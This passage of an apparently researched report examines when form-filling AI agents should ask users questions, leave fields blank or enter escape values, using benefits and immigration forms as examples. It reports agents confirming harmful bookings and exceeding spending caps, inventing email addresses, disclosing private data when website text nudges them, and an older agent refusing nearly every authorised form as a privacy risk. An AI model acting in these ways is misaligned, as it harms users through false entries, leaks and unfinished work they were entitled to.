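| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
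| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

Claude and GPT rarely made harmful bookings, but they left more safe bookings unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without confirming 20.9% of safe bookings. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort made harmful bookings in 0.2% of runs, mostly because it ran out of steps before it finished a booking.

The agents that made harmful bookings had nearly always opened the relevant page. To test whether they understood it, Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning on, the models chose to stop on 90–97% of the harmful bookings and only 9–15% of the safe ones. When they operated the website themselves, they still made 18–51% of the harmful bookings, and in 81–89% of those cases they had chosen to stop when asked. One version wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking in 81–87% of its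 harmful runs. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what drives a model's action, but in those runs it did include the relevant fact.

Pausing runs at the review page to ask the agent whether to carry out the action as it stood helped only a little. It cut harmful confirmations by 5.3 percentage points for agents without reasoning and 11.5 points for agents with it. The agents stopped in 29–45% of harmful cases when the relevant fact about the person was on the site they were looking at, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

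The same could happen if the claimant mentions her cousin at the start and the agent reaches the household question six pages later. A final check that just asks "Is this form correct?" will probably miss what she said. A better check would put her statement next to the household-size answer and ask whether they agree. *SEAM* offers some support for this, because a warning stopped the agents far more often when it was in the user's instructions than when they read it on the screen. But the researchers didn't test notes that an agent had written for itself.

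The agents also neglected ordinary limits. When the screen showed a spending cap instead of a health warning, a DeepSeek model exceeded the cap in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% of runs with reasoning. The test used artificial websites and ran each version once per configuration, so the exact rates may not apply to real forms.

### Which doubts software can detect

Some checks do not depend on the model recognising its own doubt. Software can reliably detect when an answer has no source. It can also detect when two sources disagree, such as a pay slip and a lease with different addresses, as long as both have been matched to the same field. A developer can also list the fields that always need confirmation, such as a checkbox that withdraws a claim.

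Ambiguity is harder to detect. Repeated answers can reveal it if the model sometimes gives the other answer, and conformal prediction can reveal it if the model gives that answer a high enough score. If the model never counts a cousin as part of the household and gives that answer a very low score, neither method will prompt a question about him.

No method that relies only on the agent's own answers can reliably catch a confident misreading. Suppose an agent adds up four weekly pay slips when the program's rules require a different calculation. Every number it used has a source, ten runs might all give $1,800 with 95% confidence, and conformal prediction might keep only that answer. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the agent's forms with correct ones, field by field, or check its method against the rules.

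Once a developer finds a misreading, a fixed rule can keep it from happening again. For example, the agent can ask about meals whenever someone else lives at the address, no matter how confident the model is.

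## When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent should interrupt the user when her answer is likely to prevent more harm than the interruption causes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) turned this idea into a calculation for LookOut, an early Microsoft program similar to today's form-filling agents. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment without asking.

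### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz compares these options by expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The outcome values below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

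If there is a 50% chance that she wants the appointment, filling it in has an expected utility of 0.50, doing nothing has 0.65 and asking has 0.80, so the program should ask. With these values, doing nothing is best below 33%, filling in the appointment is best above 87.5%, and asking is best in between. The program only has to compare its estimate of the probability with those two thresholds.

The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If she is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth 0.1 less in both columns, and the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 44% and 75%. LookOut could also wait for a better moment. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before turning to their calendars, found that they spent longer on longer messages, and used the results to time the program's offers of help.

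A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm, because the user saw the appointment and could change it before saving it. If the program couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the right week. By the same reasoning, a form-filling agent has a much stronger case for asking, because an income box on a benefits form accepts only one number, and the agent may submit that number to a government office. Horvitz didn't test whether people got better results with these thresholds than without them, so the paper supports the method but not any particular threshold.

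### The rule for a single field

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the agent's own answer is wrong, and an error would cost the user *L*. If the agent enters the answer without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user spends *c* in time and attention, and there is still a probability *q* that the final answer is wrong, perhaps because she misremembers. The expected cost of asking is therefore *qL* + *c*. Asking is better when

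(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

This formula follows from the same comparison, with losses in place of utilities, though Horvitz doesn't give it. The example below applies it to two fields, again with illustrative figures.

| Field | *p* | *q* | *L* | *c* | Errors avoided are worth | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 0.10 | 0.02 | $600 | $1 | $48 | Yes |
| Format of a phone number | 0.02 | 0.01 | $2 | $1 | $0.02 | No |

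The $600 loss is plausible for an income error in the claimant's food-assistance renewal. When the agent treated the $520 pay slip as typical, she lost $72 a month, which adds up to $600 in a little over eight months. The wrong phone format might only produce an error message that takes a moment to fix. The $1 cost of asking covers four minutes of the user's time at $15 an hour, and a short question should take less than that.

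The agent doesn't need a precise value of *p*. We can rewrite the rule as *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*, where the right-hand side is the threshold above which the agent should ask. For income, the threshold is about 2.2%, so an agent that estimates its chance of error at 5% when it is really 10% will still ask. For the phone format, the threshold is 51%, so the agent should ask only if its answer is more likely wrong than right. The rule fails when the agent is confident in a misreading, because it will then put *p* close to zero and never ask.

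### A user who doesn't know the answer

The value of a question depends on how much better the user's answer will be than the agent's guess. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has the wrong household size, and that the error would cost $1,000. The claimant may not know whether her cousin counts as part of her household under the program's rules, so asking "How many people are in your household?" might lower the chance of error only to 28%, which is worth $20. Asking whether she and her cousin usually buy food and cook together might lower it to 5%, which is worth $250. Both questions take about the same time to answer.

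If the user knows no more than the agent, *q* equals *p* and the agent has interrupted her for nothing. If she feels obliged to answer anyway, her guess might be less accurate than the agent's, and the agent may then record it as a source-backed value because it came from her. The agent can avoid this by offering "I'm not sure" as a reply.

The agent often can't tell in advance whether the claimant will know the answer. Suppose only one claimant in four could answer the income question, and the rest would say they couldn't. Asking would still avoid $12 of errors on average, a quarter of the $48, for $1. Spending 20 minutes looking for another pay slip would cost her $5 at the same hourly rate, still far less than $48. The agent should tell her why it needs the pay slip so that she can decide whether to look for it.

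If the answer may be in the user's documents or the program's rules, the agent should look there first, because that can reduce *p* without taking up her time.

### Harm that nobody can undo

*L* depends on whether someone can correct the mistake. Suppose an income error would cost $600 if uncorrected, but there is an 80% chance that a caseworker would notice it in time for the claimant to fix it with $10 worth of effort. The expected loss is then 0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $10 = $128. With the earlier probabilities, asking avoids about $10 of expected loss, so the question is still worth asking, but by a smaller margin.

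Some mistakes can't be undone. A law firm once applied for a final divorce order by accident, and an English court refused to cancel it. For a step like that, *p* is the probability that the client doesn't want it. Suppose *p* is only 0.1%, asking would reduce it to 0.01%, and an unwanted step would do $50,000 of harm. Asking then avoids $45 of expected harm, so an agent that is 99.9% sure should still ask.

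Developers can't easily check whether an agent that claims 99.9% certainty is right that often. A thousand such cases should contain only about one error, and an agent that was wrong five times as often would still look nearly perfect. If a mistake could cause a very large loss, or one that can't sensibly be measured in dollars, such as losing the right to live in a country, it is safer to require confirmation every time than to let the agent calculate whether to ask.

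An agent can usually leave its questions until late in the task. Typing a wrong answer into an unsent form does no harm, so the agent can fill in what it knows and ask before it submits. This assumes that the website doesn't treat an earlier click as final.

### Asking several questions at once

The user has to stop what she is doing to answer a question, but she has to stop only once if the agent asks several together. Suppose each interruption costs 80 cents and answering each question takes another 20 cents' worth of her time. Asking five questions separately costs $5, while asking them together costs $1.80.

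Some questions are worth asking only when grouped with others. If two questions would each save 70 cents, neither justifies a $1 interruption alone, but asking both saves $1.40 and costs $1.20. Once the agent has a good reason to interrupt the user, it can add any other question that would save more than 20 cents, which still rules out the phone-format question.

The agent can't always collect its questions in advance, because an answer on one page may determine what the next page contains. It can sometimes ask a conditional question, such as "Do you and your cousin usually buy food and cook together, and if so, what does he earn?" This saves an interruption if the answer to the first part is yes, and adds almost no work for the claimant if it is no.

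Waiting for a reply can also cost the user more than answering the question. If the claimant's certification period has ended, each day of delay in filing costs her about $5.40 of a $162 monthly benefit. A two-day wait therefore raises the cost of asking from $1 to $11.80. Asking about her income would still be worthwhile, but asking a question worth only $5 no longer would be. Under SNAP, she can avoid the loss by filing an incomplete application first. Many other forms have a deadline but no such option, and for those the agent should ask as early as possible.

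### Microsoft's eight cases

Microsoft gave its Fara-1.5 browser agents a fixed rule instead of a calculation. Awadallah and colleagues sort tasks into eight cases by whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, supplied the task details, and supplied the personal data the form requires.

| What the user has supplied | Without permission to submit | With permission to submit |
|---|---|---|
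| Neither task details nor personal data | Ask for the required answers, then for permission | Ask for the required answers, then submit |
| Task details only | Ask for anything missing, then for permission | Fill in what the user provided, then submit |
| Personal data only | Ask for anything missing, then for permission | Ask for anything missing, then submit |
| Both | Fill in the form, then ask for permission | Fill in the form and submit without asking |

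The request "Please book me a flight" belongs in the top left cell because the agent lacks the dates, the passenger's name and permission to buy. If a user gives her name, email address, phone number and the topic to select, and adds "Submit it", the agent has no reason to interrupt her. On a form with several pages, the agent asks for everything missing from one page together before it moves to the next.

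One cell in the table looks inconsistent with the general principle Awadallah and colleagues attach to it, that the agent must stop wherever one of the three conditions isn't met. When the user has given permission and the task details but no personal data, the expected behaviour doesn't include a question, even though a registration form would normally require a name. Under the general principle, the agent would stop and ask for the name.

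To teach the agents this behaviour, the researchers had a stronger model complete tasks and trained the Fara models to imitate its successful runs. They based the form tasks on 133 real forms made with Tally, an online form builder, and covered all eight cases. One copy of GPT-5.4 operated the browser while another played the user, supplying missing details or permission when asked. After filtering, 8,505 runs remained, averaging 27.3 steps each.

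The simulated user was more restricted on ordinary live websites, where a helpful reply might have led the agent to create a real account or buy something. A separate check screened each question before the simulated user could reply. If the question concerned a login, a purchase, a message or another step with real consequences, the software stopped and discarded the run. The simulated user answered only harmless questions, such as how to sort or filter results. The agents therefore had to learn about consequential questions mostly from the form tasks and the team's imitation websites.

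A verifier then decided which runs were suitable for training. A language model read the user's request and the screenshots, worked out which fields the pages required, and assigned the run to one of the eight cases. The verifier compared the agent's behaviour with what that case required, and rejected any run in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval. A run also had to pass separate checks for correctness and efficiency, so an agent couldn't make up for an unauthorised submission by finishing the task well.

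The training also reduced unnecessary refusals. On test forms where the user had supplied everything and given permission to submit, the older Fara-7B scored 0% because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new runs scored roughly 80%. Refusing a complete and authorised form doesn't protect the user, who still has to fill it in.

The feedback form mentioned earlier is an example of this rule. The user, Amanda Foster, had left out her answer to "What can Olga Petrova do better to improve?", a required question about a colleague. The agent asked for the exact comment, offered to take a short sentence or bullet points, and then relied on her earlier permission to submit.

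The calculation gives the same result. An invented criticism of a real colleague would almost certainly not be what Foster wanted to say, and she could supply a sentence in under a minute. Asking again for permission to submit would have gained little, since she had just dictated the only missing answer. Asking again would have been worthwhile if the agent had also inferred one of the ratings, because her earlier permission wouldn't show that she agreed with a rating she had never seen.

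### Where the fixed rule and the calculation disagree

The eight cases don't distinguish between fields by how much harm an error would do. If a required field is for how the user heard about a company, an agent following the fixed rule would interrupt her, while one using the calculation might pick "Other" and tell her. With the claimant's income, the risk is that the agent won't ask when it should. Because she has supplied her pay slips, a verifier could easily decide that her task is fully specified and let the agent enter an inferred figure. Awadallah and colleagues say elsewhere that an ambiguous task is also a critical point, but the agent or the verifier would first have to notice that "monthly" is ambiguous.

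A practical advantage of the fixed rule is that a reviewer can check it from the screenshots, which show whether a required answer was missing and whether the agent asked for it. To check the calculation, she would have to know the agent's estimates and whether they were reasonable. An agent biased toward finishing its task could also justify almost any guess by choosing a low enough value for *L*.

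Developers can combine the two. They can use a fixed rule for missing personal data and irreversible steps, where the agent shouldn't have any discretion. They can then use the calculation for inferred values, where always asking would produce far too many questions.

The benchmark results for Fara-1.5 don't show whether its questions help, because the tests had no user to answer them. The training tasks don't show this either, because their simulated user was there to supply whatever the agent needed, and answering took it no effort. In the formula, *q* and *c* were therefore both close to zero, whereas real users forget things and get annoyed. The team reports that people in its internal studies had smoother interactions and better control over their tasks, but gives no figures. A better test would give the same people the same forms with and without the agent's questions, then compare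 the errors and the time they spent.

### Asking or stating an assumption

Developers' written guidance mostly leaves the model to judge when a question is worthwhile. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. OpenAI also calls for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

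According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. An agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which covers subgoals and costs as well as actions. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates don't mention a change to the guidance on clarifying questions, though the August update clarified how models should handle unsupported premises.

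One rule in the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to state assumptions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, which in the Model Spec means that context alone can override it. If a user says "just get it done", a model might reasonably take that as an instruction not to ask. But a claimant who says it may only mean that she is tired of the form, and she may not realise that the agent is about to guess her income.

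OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for developers using an earlier model, is more specific. It suggests telling the model to answer an ambiguous request with either up to three precise questions or two or three interpretations with labeled assumptions. The second option works well in a chat, where the user can pick the interpretation she meant. But a form accepts only one answer, so the agent would have to show her the alternatives before submitting anything.

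Stating an assumption takes less of the user's attention than asking a question, but she may not read it. The formula can show when this is a good compromise. Suppose the agent's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A note such as "I assumed your hours vary like this every month" takes 20 cents' worth of attention and reduces the chance to 6%, because some users will notice a mistake and correct it. A question costs $1 and reduces the chance to 2%. The table shows the total expected cost, including the cost of the remaining errors, for fields where an error costs different amounts.

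| Cost of an error | Enter the answer silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | $0.32 | $1.04 |
| $15 | $1.50 | $1.10 | $1.30 |
| $600 | $60.00 | $36.20 | $13.00 |

With these figures, guessing silently is cheapest if an error would cost less than $5, stating the assumption is cheapest between $5 and $20, and asking is cheapest above $20. The exact boundaries depend on numbers I made up for illustration, but the order is likely to hold whenever users sometimes overlook notes and questions take longer to deal with than notes do. An agent that only states its assumption about a claimant's income saves her 80 cents' worth of attention at an expected cost of $24.

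Microsoft's *Design interaction behavior*, a guide for people who design AI assistants, distinguishes between missing and ambiguous information. If required data is missing, the assistant should say what is missing and ask for the minimum it needs. If the request is ambiguous, it should name the ambiguity and ask one question. This distinction suits forms better than the advice to ask "as appropriate", because an agent can't guess a phone number that the user never gave.

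### The case against asking often

People use an agent to avoid filling in a form themselves. If the agent asks about every field on a 40-field form, the user still has to supply every answer, and it takes longer than filling in the form herself. She may also give up, and an unfinished application can harm her more than a wrong answer would.

Frequent questions can also make the important ones less useful because the user answers them less carefully, a problem related to confirmation fatigue. Suppose an agent asks 20 trivial questions before it asks about income. At $1 each, they cost the user $20 of her time. If they also make her careless, and the chance of a wrong income answer rises from 2% to 6%, the expected cost of errors rises by $24.

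Vague requests are common enough that always asking would be very intrusive. *Overcoming RLHF*, a 2024 paper on how chatbots should respond to such requests, examined 600 queries from a public collection of conversations and found that more than 23% were severely underspecified. In one of its examples, a user asks whether her outfit is appropriate for an event. A chatbot could ask what she is wearing and what the dress code is, or it could ask less relevant questions, such as her height and favourite colour. It could also list every factor that might matter, which avoids a question but leaves her to work out the answer.

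These are good reasons to drop low-value questions, but they don't justify guessing when an error would be serious. The formula accounts for fatigue if *c* includes the damage a question does to later answers. The agent should then require each further question to be more valuable, and ask the most valuable ones first in case the user stops responding. It can also keep a record of earlier answers, as US tax preparers do, so it doesn't ask about the same fact twice.

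Current agents could ask much better questions without asking more of them. In *PersonaCUABench*, more than half of their questions concerned a requirement that the simulated user had already stated. This is one of the worst uses of an interruption, because it gives the agent no new information and shows the user that the agent missed what they said.

The training runs for Fara-1.5 contain far more questions, with at least one in 71% of the form-filling runs. The researchers deliberately created tasks in which information or permission was missing, so the figure mostly reflects their choice of tasks rather than how often agents ask real users. To find out whether an agent asks too much, a developer would need records from real use, including how often users changed an answer after a question and how often they abandoned the form.

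Developers also have a conflict of interest when they set the threshold. They may lose customers if their agent asks too many questions, but the person who signed the form usually bears the consequences if it guesses wrong on a benefits claim or a tax return. A developer who thinks mainly about keeping customers will therefore tend to make the agent ask too little, and may never hear about the errors.

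Letting users choose the threshold reduces this problem. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the probabilities at which the program asked or acted, or enter how much they valued each outcome. Few claimants would want to enter probabilities, but most could choose between "ask me only about things that could change my payment" and "ask me whenever you're unsure". Under either setting, the agent should get permission for irreversible steps, because a user who asked for fewer questions about her income hasn't agreed to let the agent withdraw her claim.

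## When is a blank field better than a question?

A blank field is better than a question when the recipient doesn't need the answer and won't misread the gap. Leaving the field blank avoids a false statement and spares the user an interruption. But an empty field can mean several things, and the recipient may choose the wrong one.

### What an empty box can mean

Suppose the claimant's food-assistance form has a box for what other people in her home pay her for a room. If the box is empty, a caseworker could read it in any of these ways:

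- No: her cousin doesn't pay for his room.
- None: he normally pays, but he paid nothing this month.
- Unknown: he covers some of the bills, and she hasn't worked out how much that comes to.
- Not applicable: no other adult lives with her.
- Declined: she would rather not say.
- Overlooked: she or her agent missed the box.

The caseworker can't tell why the field is blank without contacting the claimant. If the cousin pays nothing or doesn't live there, the agency has no income to count, but there may be some if the claimant doesn't know, won't say or missed the box.

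### Three fields compared

The table shows what the claimant risks with each choice, using the benefit amounts worked out earlier.

| Field | Guess | Leave blank | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number (optional) | The agency calls a stranger | The agency has to write to her instead | She spends time on a detail the form doesn't require |
| Household size (required) | Her benefit could be $246 a month too high or too low | The website may refuse the form, or the agency may have to contact her | She may guess if she doesn't know the program's definition |
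| Monthly income (required) | She could be overpaid by $33 a month or lose $72 a month | The agency can't work out her benefit | She can explain the $380 week but not the state's multiplier |

A blank is reasonable only for the phone number. But the agency might want to interview her by phone, so an agent that is already asking about her cousin could easily ask for the number in the same message. Leaving household size or income blank only postpones the question, though an incomplete application can still secure an earlier filing date.

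An optional field can also matter more than a required one, because "optional" only means that the website will accept the form without an answer. Suppose the form doesn't require the claimant's housing costs, and an agent leaves them out because it skips every optional field. The agent has made no false statement, but if the claimant's rent is high enough, she could lose the whole housing deduction of $769, which is worth about $231 a month in benefits (30% of $769).

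### The immigration forms that came back

From 7 October 2019, US Citizenship and Immigration Services rejected asylum applications on Form I-589 if any field was blank. On 30 December 2019 it extended the policy to Form I-918, the petition for a U visa, which protects victims of certain crimes, and to the supplement for their relatives. These dates come from the *Settlement Agreement* (2021), which ended a lawsuit over the policy brought by the Northwest Immigrant Rights Project and other groups.

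USCIS staff often used to take a blank to mean that the question didn't apply, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS rejecting certain application forms for incompleteness*. If an officer later found a relevant answer missing, the agency would often ask for it. Under a later policy, USCIS rejected forms from people with no middle name who had left that box empty.

Hardy (2020) analysed 189 asylum applications in *USCIS Accountability*, written for the American Immigration Lawyers Association. The most common blanks included middle names, other names used, and the applicant's name in her native alphabet. On U visa petitions, they included apartment numbers. The sample was small and may not be typical, but few of these blanks could have affected whether someone qualified for protection.

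Hardy found that USCIS had rejected forms even when the box was filled in, because the applicant had written "None", "Not Applicable" or a dash where the agency wanted "N/A". An applicant could have her form rejected even if she followed the published instruction, since the agency's alert for the U visa petition accepted "none", "unknown" or "n/a", as quoted by the CIS Ombudsman (2020), an office that handles complaints about USCIS.

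Even under this policy, applicants had to leave some fields blank. The asylum rejection notice from November 2020 instructed them to answer "no" to certain questions that didn't apply and leave the rest of each one blank. An agent that typed "N/A" into every remaining space would have violated that instruction.

A rejection could do lasting damage. People generally have to apply for asylum within a year of arriving in the US, and a rejected application didn't count as filed. In one case Hardy describes, USCIS took from 30 October 2019 to 3 January 2020 to reject a form. During such a delay, applicants aged 17 could lose their status as unaccompanied children, and the police certificate required for a U visa petition could expire.

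Three applicants sued on 19 November 2020, in *Vangala v. USCIS*, and the agency halted the policy on 22 December. It identified 43,501 asylum applications and 17,000 U visa petitions that it might have rejected for blanks, and acknowledged there might be others it couldn't identify. A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2021. Applicants had a year to resubmit their forms or report that they had already done so, and USCIS would then treat the forms as filed on the original date.

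A much narrower rule replaced the policy. Schmidt (2020), in *Updated Form I-589 Intake Policy for 12/23/20 Implementation*, told USCIS staff to reject an asylum application for blanks only if it lacked information needed to create the applicant's record. Nine fields held that information, covering the applicant's name, address, date of birth, country of birth and citizenship. Staff still had to reject unsigned forms.

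In April 2021, USCIS (2021) confirmed that it had returned to its earlier criteria for all forms, and it also named Form I-612, a waiver application that the settlement doesn't mention. But *USCIS Confirms Elimination of “Blank Space” Criteria*, a copy of the announcement, warns that USCIS might still reject a form if the applicant left required spaces blank.

### What USCIS and the immigration courts accept now

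The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the policy as no longer in effect, but the settlement's three-year bar on USCIS reviving it expired in July 2024. According to AILA's *USCIS Provides Tips for Filing Forms by Mail*, USCIS now tells people who file by mail to complete the entire form unless it directs them to skip something, and warns that it may reject forms with missing information.

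Applicants may also have fewer chances to fix an omission. USCIS's *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026), a policy issued on 5 August, lets officers deny many requests without first asking for missing required evidence. The policy covers supporting documents, not blank fields, and asylum has separate rules. But an agent shouldn't assume that an official will ask about whatever it left out.

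Immigration courts, which also handle asylum applications, apply their own standard. In *Matter of C-A-R-R-* (2025), the Board of Immigration Appeals required "a specific substantive answer to every question" but allowed applicants to leave irrelevant boxes empty, such as spare spaces for children they don't have. *Fighting for a Day in Court* (Neilson, Méndez and Arellano, 2025) compares the applications in that case. The versions that the immigration judge found incomplete said only that gangs with machetes were after the applicant. The version the Board accepted described two threats but gave no dates.

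Neilson and colleagues, who advise lawyers for asylum seekers, say that judges have since used the decision to dismiss applications without a hearing. An agent that typed "unknown" under "What harm do you fear?" would therefore put the applicant in about as much danger as if it had left the field blank. It is safest for an agent to follow the form's current instructions and to treat a blank about a child the applicant doesn't have differently from a blank about persecution.

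### Optional fields and details within reach

The best argument for leaving a field blank is that the form may include fields for information the user doesn't want to disclose. A person can ignore a field that seems intrusive, but an agent may fill it in because it can find an answer and the field looks like part of the task.

Cheong and colleagues tested this with four tasks: a job application, a shop return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. The agent received a summary of what the user was willing to share, but the summary lacked one required detail. The agent could find that detail by opening more sensitive material, such as the user's account pages or medical documents.

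The researchers also wrote text for the website suggesting that extra details would reduce follow-up or help with coordination. They didn't hide any commands on the page or tell the agents to look in private records, so the agents had to decide whether a helpful-sounding suggestion was a reason to share more.

Across three agent programs and models from three companies, the average disclosure score was about 37%. It combines two scores for completed tasks, one for sensitive information about the user (36.2%) and one for details of other people, such as relatives and travelling companions (38.6%). The user score depends on how many sensitive categories the agent disclosed and how sensitive they were, so the average is not the share of runs in which something leaked.

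Leaving a detail out of the summary often made agents disclose more of the user's information. In the shop return, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% for disclosure when the summary was complete and 58.1% when it wasn't. On the medical form, its score rose from 44.5% to 81.3%. An agent looking for one fact reads others along the way, and it may then enter those in the optional fields.

In the travel booking task, several models showed the opposite pattern. They completed the task and deliberately left the optional fields blank when a required detail was missing, but filled those fields with payment information and other people's contact details when the summary was complete. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the website's text influenced the agents more when they didn't have to work out how to handle a missing detail. An agent given a complete summary therefore won't necessarily keep to it.

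For the job application, the missing detail was an email address. Haiku and two Gemini models made one up in every run instead of searching for it, and the website rejected the form. The researchers think agents make up email addresses because the format is predictable, but search for order numbers and insurance numbers because those are harder to guess. This is plausible, though the evidence comes from only a few fields. If they are right, the food-assistance claimant's agent would be more likely to make up a phone number than a case number, and more likely to search her accounts for the case number.

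### Telling agents to leave blanks

Cheong and colleagues told agents to use only permitted sources and to leave a field blank if those sources didn't contain the answer. On the medical form, these instructions eliminated the disclosures but lowered the success rate. In the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 typed placeholders such as "N/A" into required fields. The website rejected the placeholders, so the agents never completed the task.

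The 77% disclosure rate given earlier for these instructions comes from the paper's introduction, but the detailed results imply a much lower rate. Agents completed 29.8% of the tasks, and 23.3% of all tasks were completed without a disclosure, so about 22% of the completed tasks involved one. The 77% appears to be the share of all attempts that didn't end in completion without a disclosure, including those that simply failed. The instructions therefore seem to have protected privacy better than the 77% figure suggests, and their main drawback seems to have been that agents finished fewer forms.

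The researchers' check just before submission worked better, but only for optional fields. A second model deleted any optional answer that it couldn't derive from the user's summary, but let every required answer through so that the task wouldn't fail. GPT-5.4 put the user's employer and job title, which weren't in the summary, into a required box about professional experience, and the check left them there. It would also have let through a made-up email address in a required field. For required fields, an agent still has to ask the user or stop.

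The scoring counted every optional field as unnecessary, but a patient may well want to name a relative on a medical form in case of emergency. Most models filled in family contacts on that form even in the version of the website without persuasive text. The tests also assumed that the user wouldn't intervene while the agent worked, so they don't show how often an agent would ask if the user could answer.

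### Judging whether a detail belongs on the form

An agent could instead judge each detail by whether it belongs on the form. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2024) takes this approach. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's allergies belong on a clinic's form but not on a job application.

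Before sharing a detail, the assistant wrote a short card describing the proposed flow of information, then decided whether the form needed it. This reasoning generally made the assistants more useful while keeping privacy leaks low. The researchers also tested harder forms that added fields for the user's Social Security and credit card numbers, whether or not those were relevant.

Norms don't settle every case, because people differ in how much they want to share. When the researchers described the user as someone who prefers to disclose little on forms, the assistant leaked less but was less useful. An agent could ask the user once, for example, "Should I fill in optional fields, or only what the form requires?" Her answer would cover most of the form, so this one question would replace many others. The agent would still need to ask about exceptions, such as the claimant's rent.

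### When an escape value is better

An escape value such as "not applicable" is better than a blank if it is true and the recipient accepts it, because it shows that someone considered the question. It is better than a guess because it doesn't make up missing information. It won't help with every agent, since *PhantomFill* found that some models ignore escape values and invent an answer.

An escape value is also a statement in the signer's name, so the agent needs a basis for it:

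- "None" states that there is nothing to report, which a lack of records doesn't establish.
- "Not applicable" states that the question doesn't concern the signer. The agent can enter it without asking if the user has said that she has no children and the field is for a child's middle name.
- "Unknown" states that the signer doesn't know, which is different from the agent not knowing. If the agent can't find her father's date of birth, it has to ask her before writing "unknown".
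- "Prefer not to say" reports a decision that only the user can make.

An escape value therefore doesn't always spare the user a question. Before entering "unknown" or "prefer not to say", the agent must know that she doesn't have the answer or doesn't want to give it.

Recipients sometimes blur these meanings. In the USCIS rejection notice attached to Schmidt's message, "N/A" stood for "not applicable/available", so it could mean either that a question was irrelevant or that the applicant lacked the information. If a form has room for an explanation, the agent can write "I have no middle name" or "I don't know the exact date". If a website offers only a fixed list, the agent has to choose the closest true option or ask the user.

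*Autofill Empty Fields with N/A* (Melhem) describes a setting in Docketwise's immigration software that prints "N/A" in every empty field. Docketwise offered it because USCIS had warned that it might reject forms with blanks. The setting would have saved lawyers a lot of typing under the 2019 policy, but it can't tell a field that doesn't apply from one the lawyer forgot. If a client changed her name when she married and nobody filled in "other names used", the software turns the omission into a false answer, which can have permanent consequences on an immigration form.

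### Telling the user what is missing

An agent that leaves something out has to tell the user before it submits the form, because she may assume the detail was included. A patient who has told her agent about an allergy will expect the clinic to know about it. If a privacy check removed the allergy from an optional box, she could be worse off than if the agent had shared too much. A claimant could also be worse off if she waits for a call from an agency that never received her phone number.

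The agent should also explain each gap, since the user's response depends on the reason. For the food-assistance renewal, it could write: "I left your phone number blank because it's optional. You can add it if you want the agency to call you. I entered 'not applicable' for a second child because you have only one child."

She doesn't need an entry for every empty box. A form may have spaces for six children when she has one, and listing the five blanks would make the line about her phone number easy to miss. The agent can group blanks that follow from one fact and list individually only those that could affect the result or that concern something she told it.

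### A rule for required and optional fields

In optional fields, the agent should enter what the user supplied for that purpose, leave the rest blank and tell her it has done so. It should ask only if an answer could bring a benefit or prevent a loss large enough to justify interrupting her, as with the rent. It shouldn't search her private accounts just to fill in an optional field.

A required field calls for more steps:

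1. Look for the answer in the sources that the user offered for the task.
2. If those sources show that an escape value is true, and the recipient accepts it, enter that.
3. Otherwise, ask the user.
4. If she doesn't know or won't say, enter an escape value that reports this, if there is one. If there isn't, stop and explain her options.

Suppose the benefits website requires a phone number, and the claimant doesn't want to give hers because she shares the phone with a former partner. The number is in her notes, but she hasn't offered it for this form, so the agent asks whether to use it and she says no. "No phone" would be false, and the agent can't enter "Prefer not to say" because the website accepts only digits. The website might accept ten zeros, and a caseworker might realise they aren't a real number, but the claimant would still be signing a form with an answer she knows is false.

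The agent should therefore leave the form unsent and explain her options. She could give another number where the agency can safely reach her, or apply on paper or in person, where she may be able to leave the field empty. She can start a food-assistance application without a phone number, so she could still protect her filing date. If she tells the agent to "just put something", it should refuse to make up a number and repeat these options.

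The outcome would be different if she refused to state her income, because the agency can't calculate her benefit without it. Changing the form or the wording wouldn't help. The agent should explain that she will probably lose the benefit if she leaves her income out, and let her decide whether to continue.

An agent can't tell from a red asterisk whether the law requires an answer or the website's designer merely wanted it. The official instructions for a government form may make this clear. But a shop or an employer can mark almost anything as required, and in GapLeak the website's operator chose the fields. An agent that treated every asterisk as permission to search the user's records would let the website's operator decide how much the user discloses.

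## How should a confirmation be designed so that people check it?

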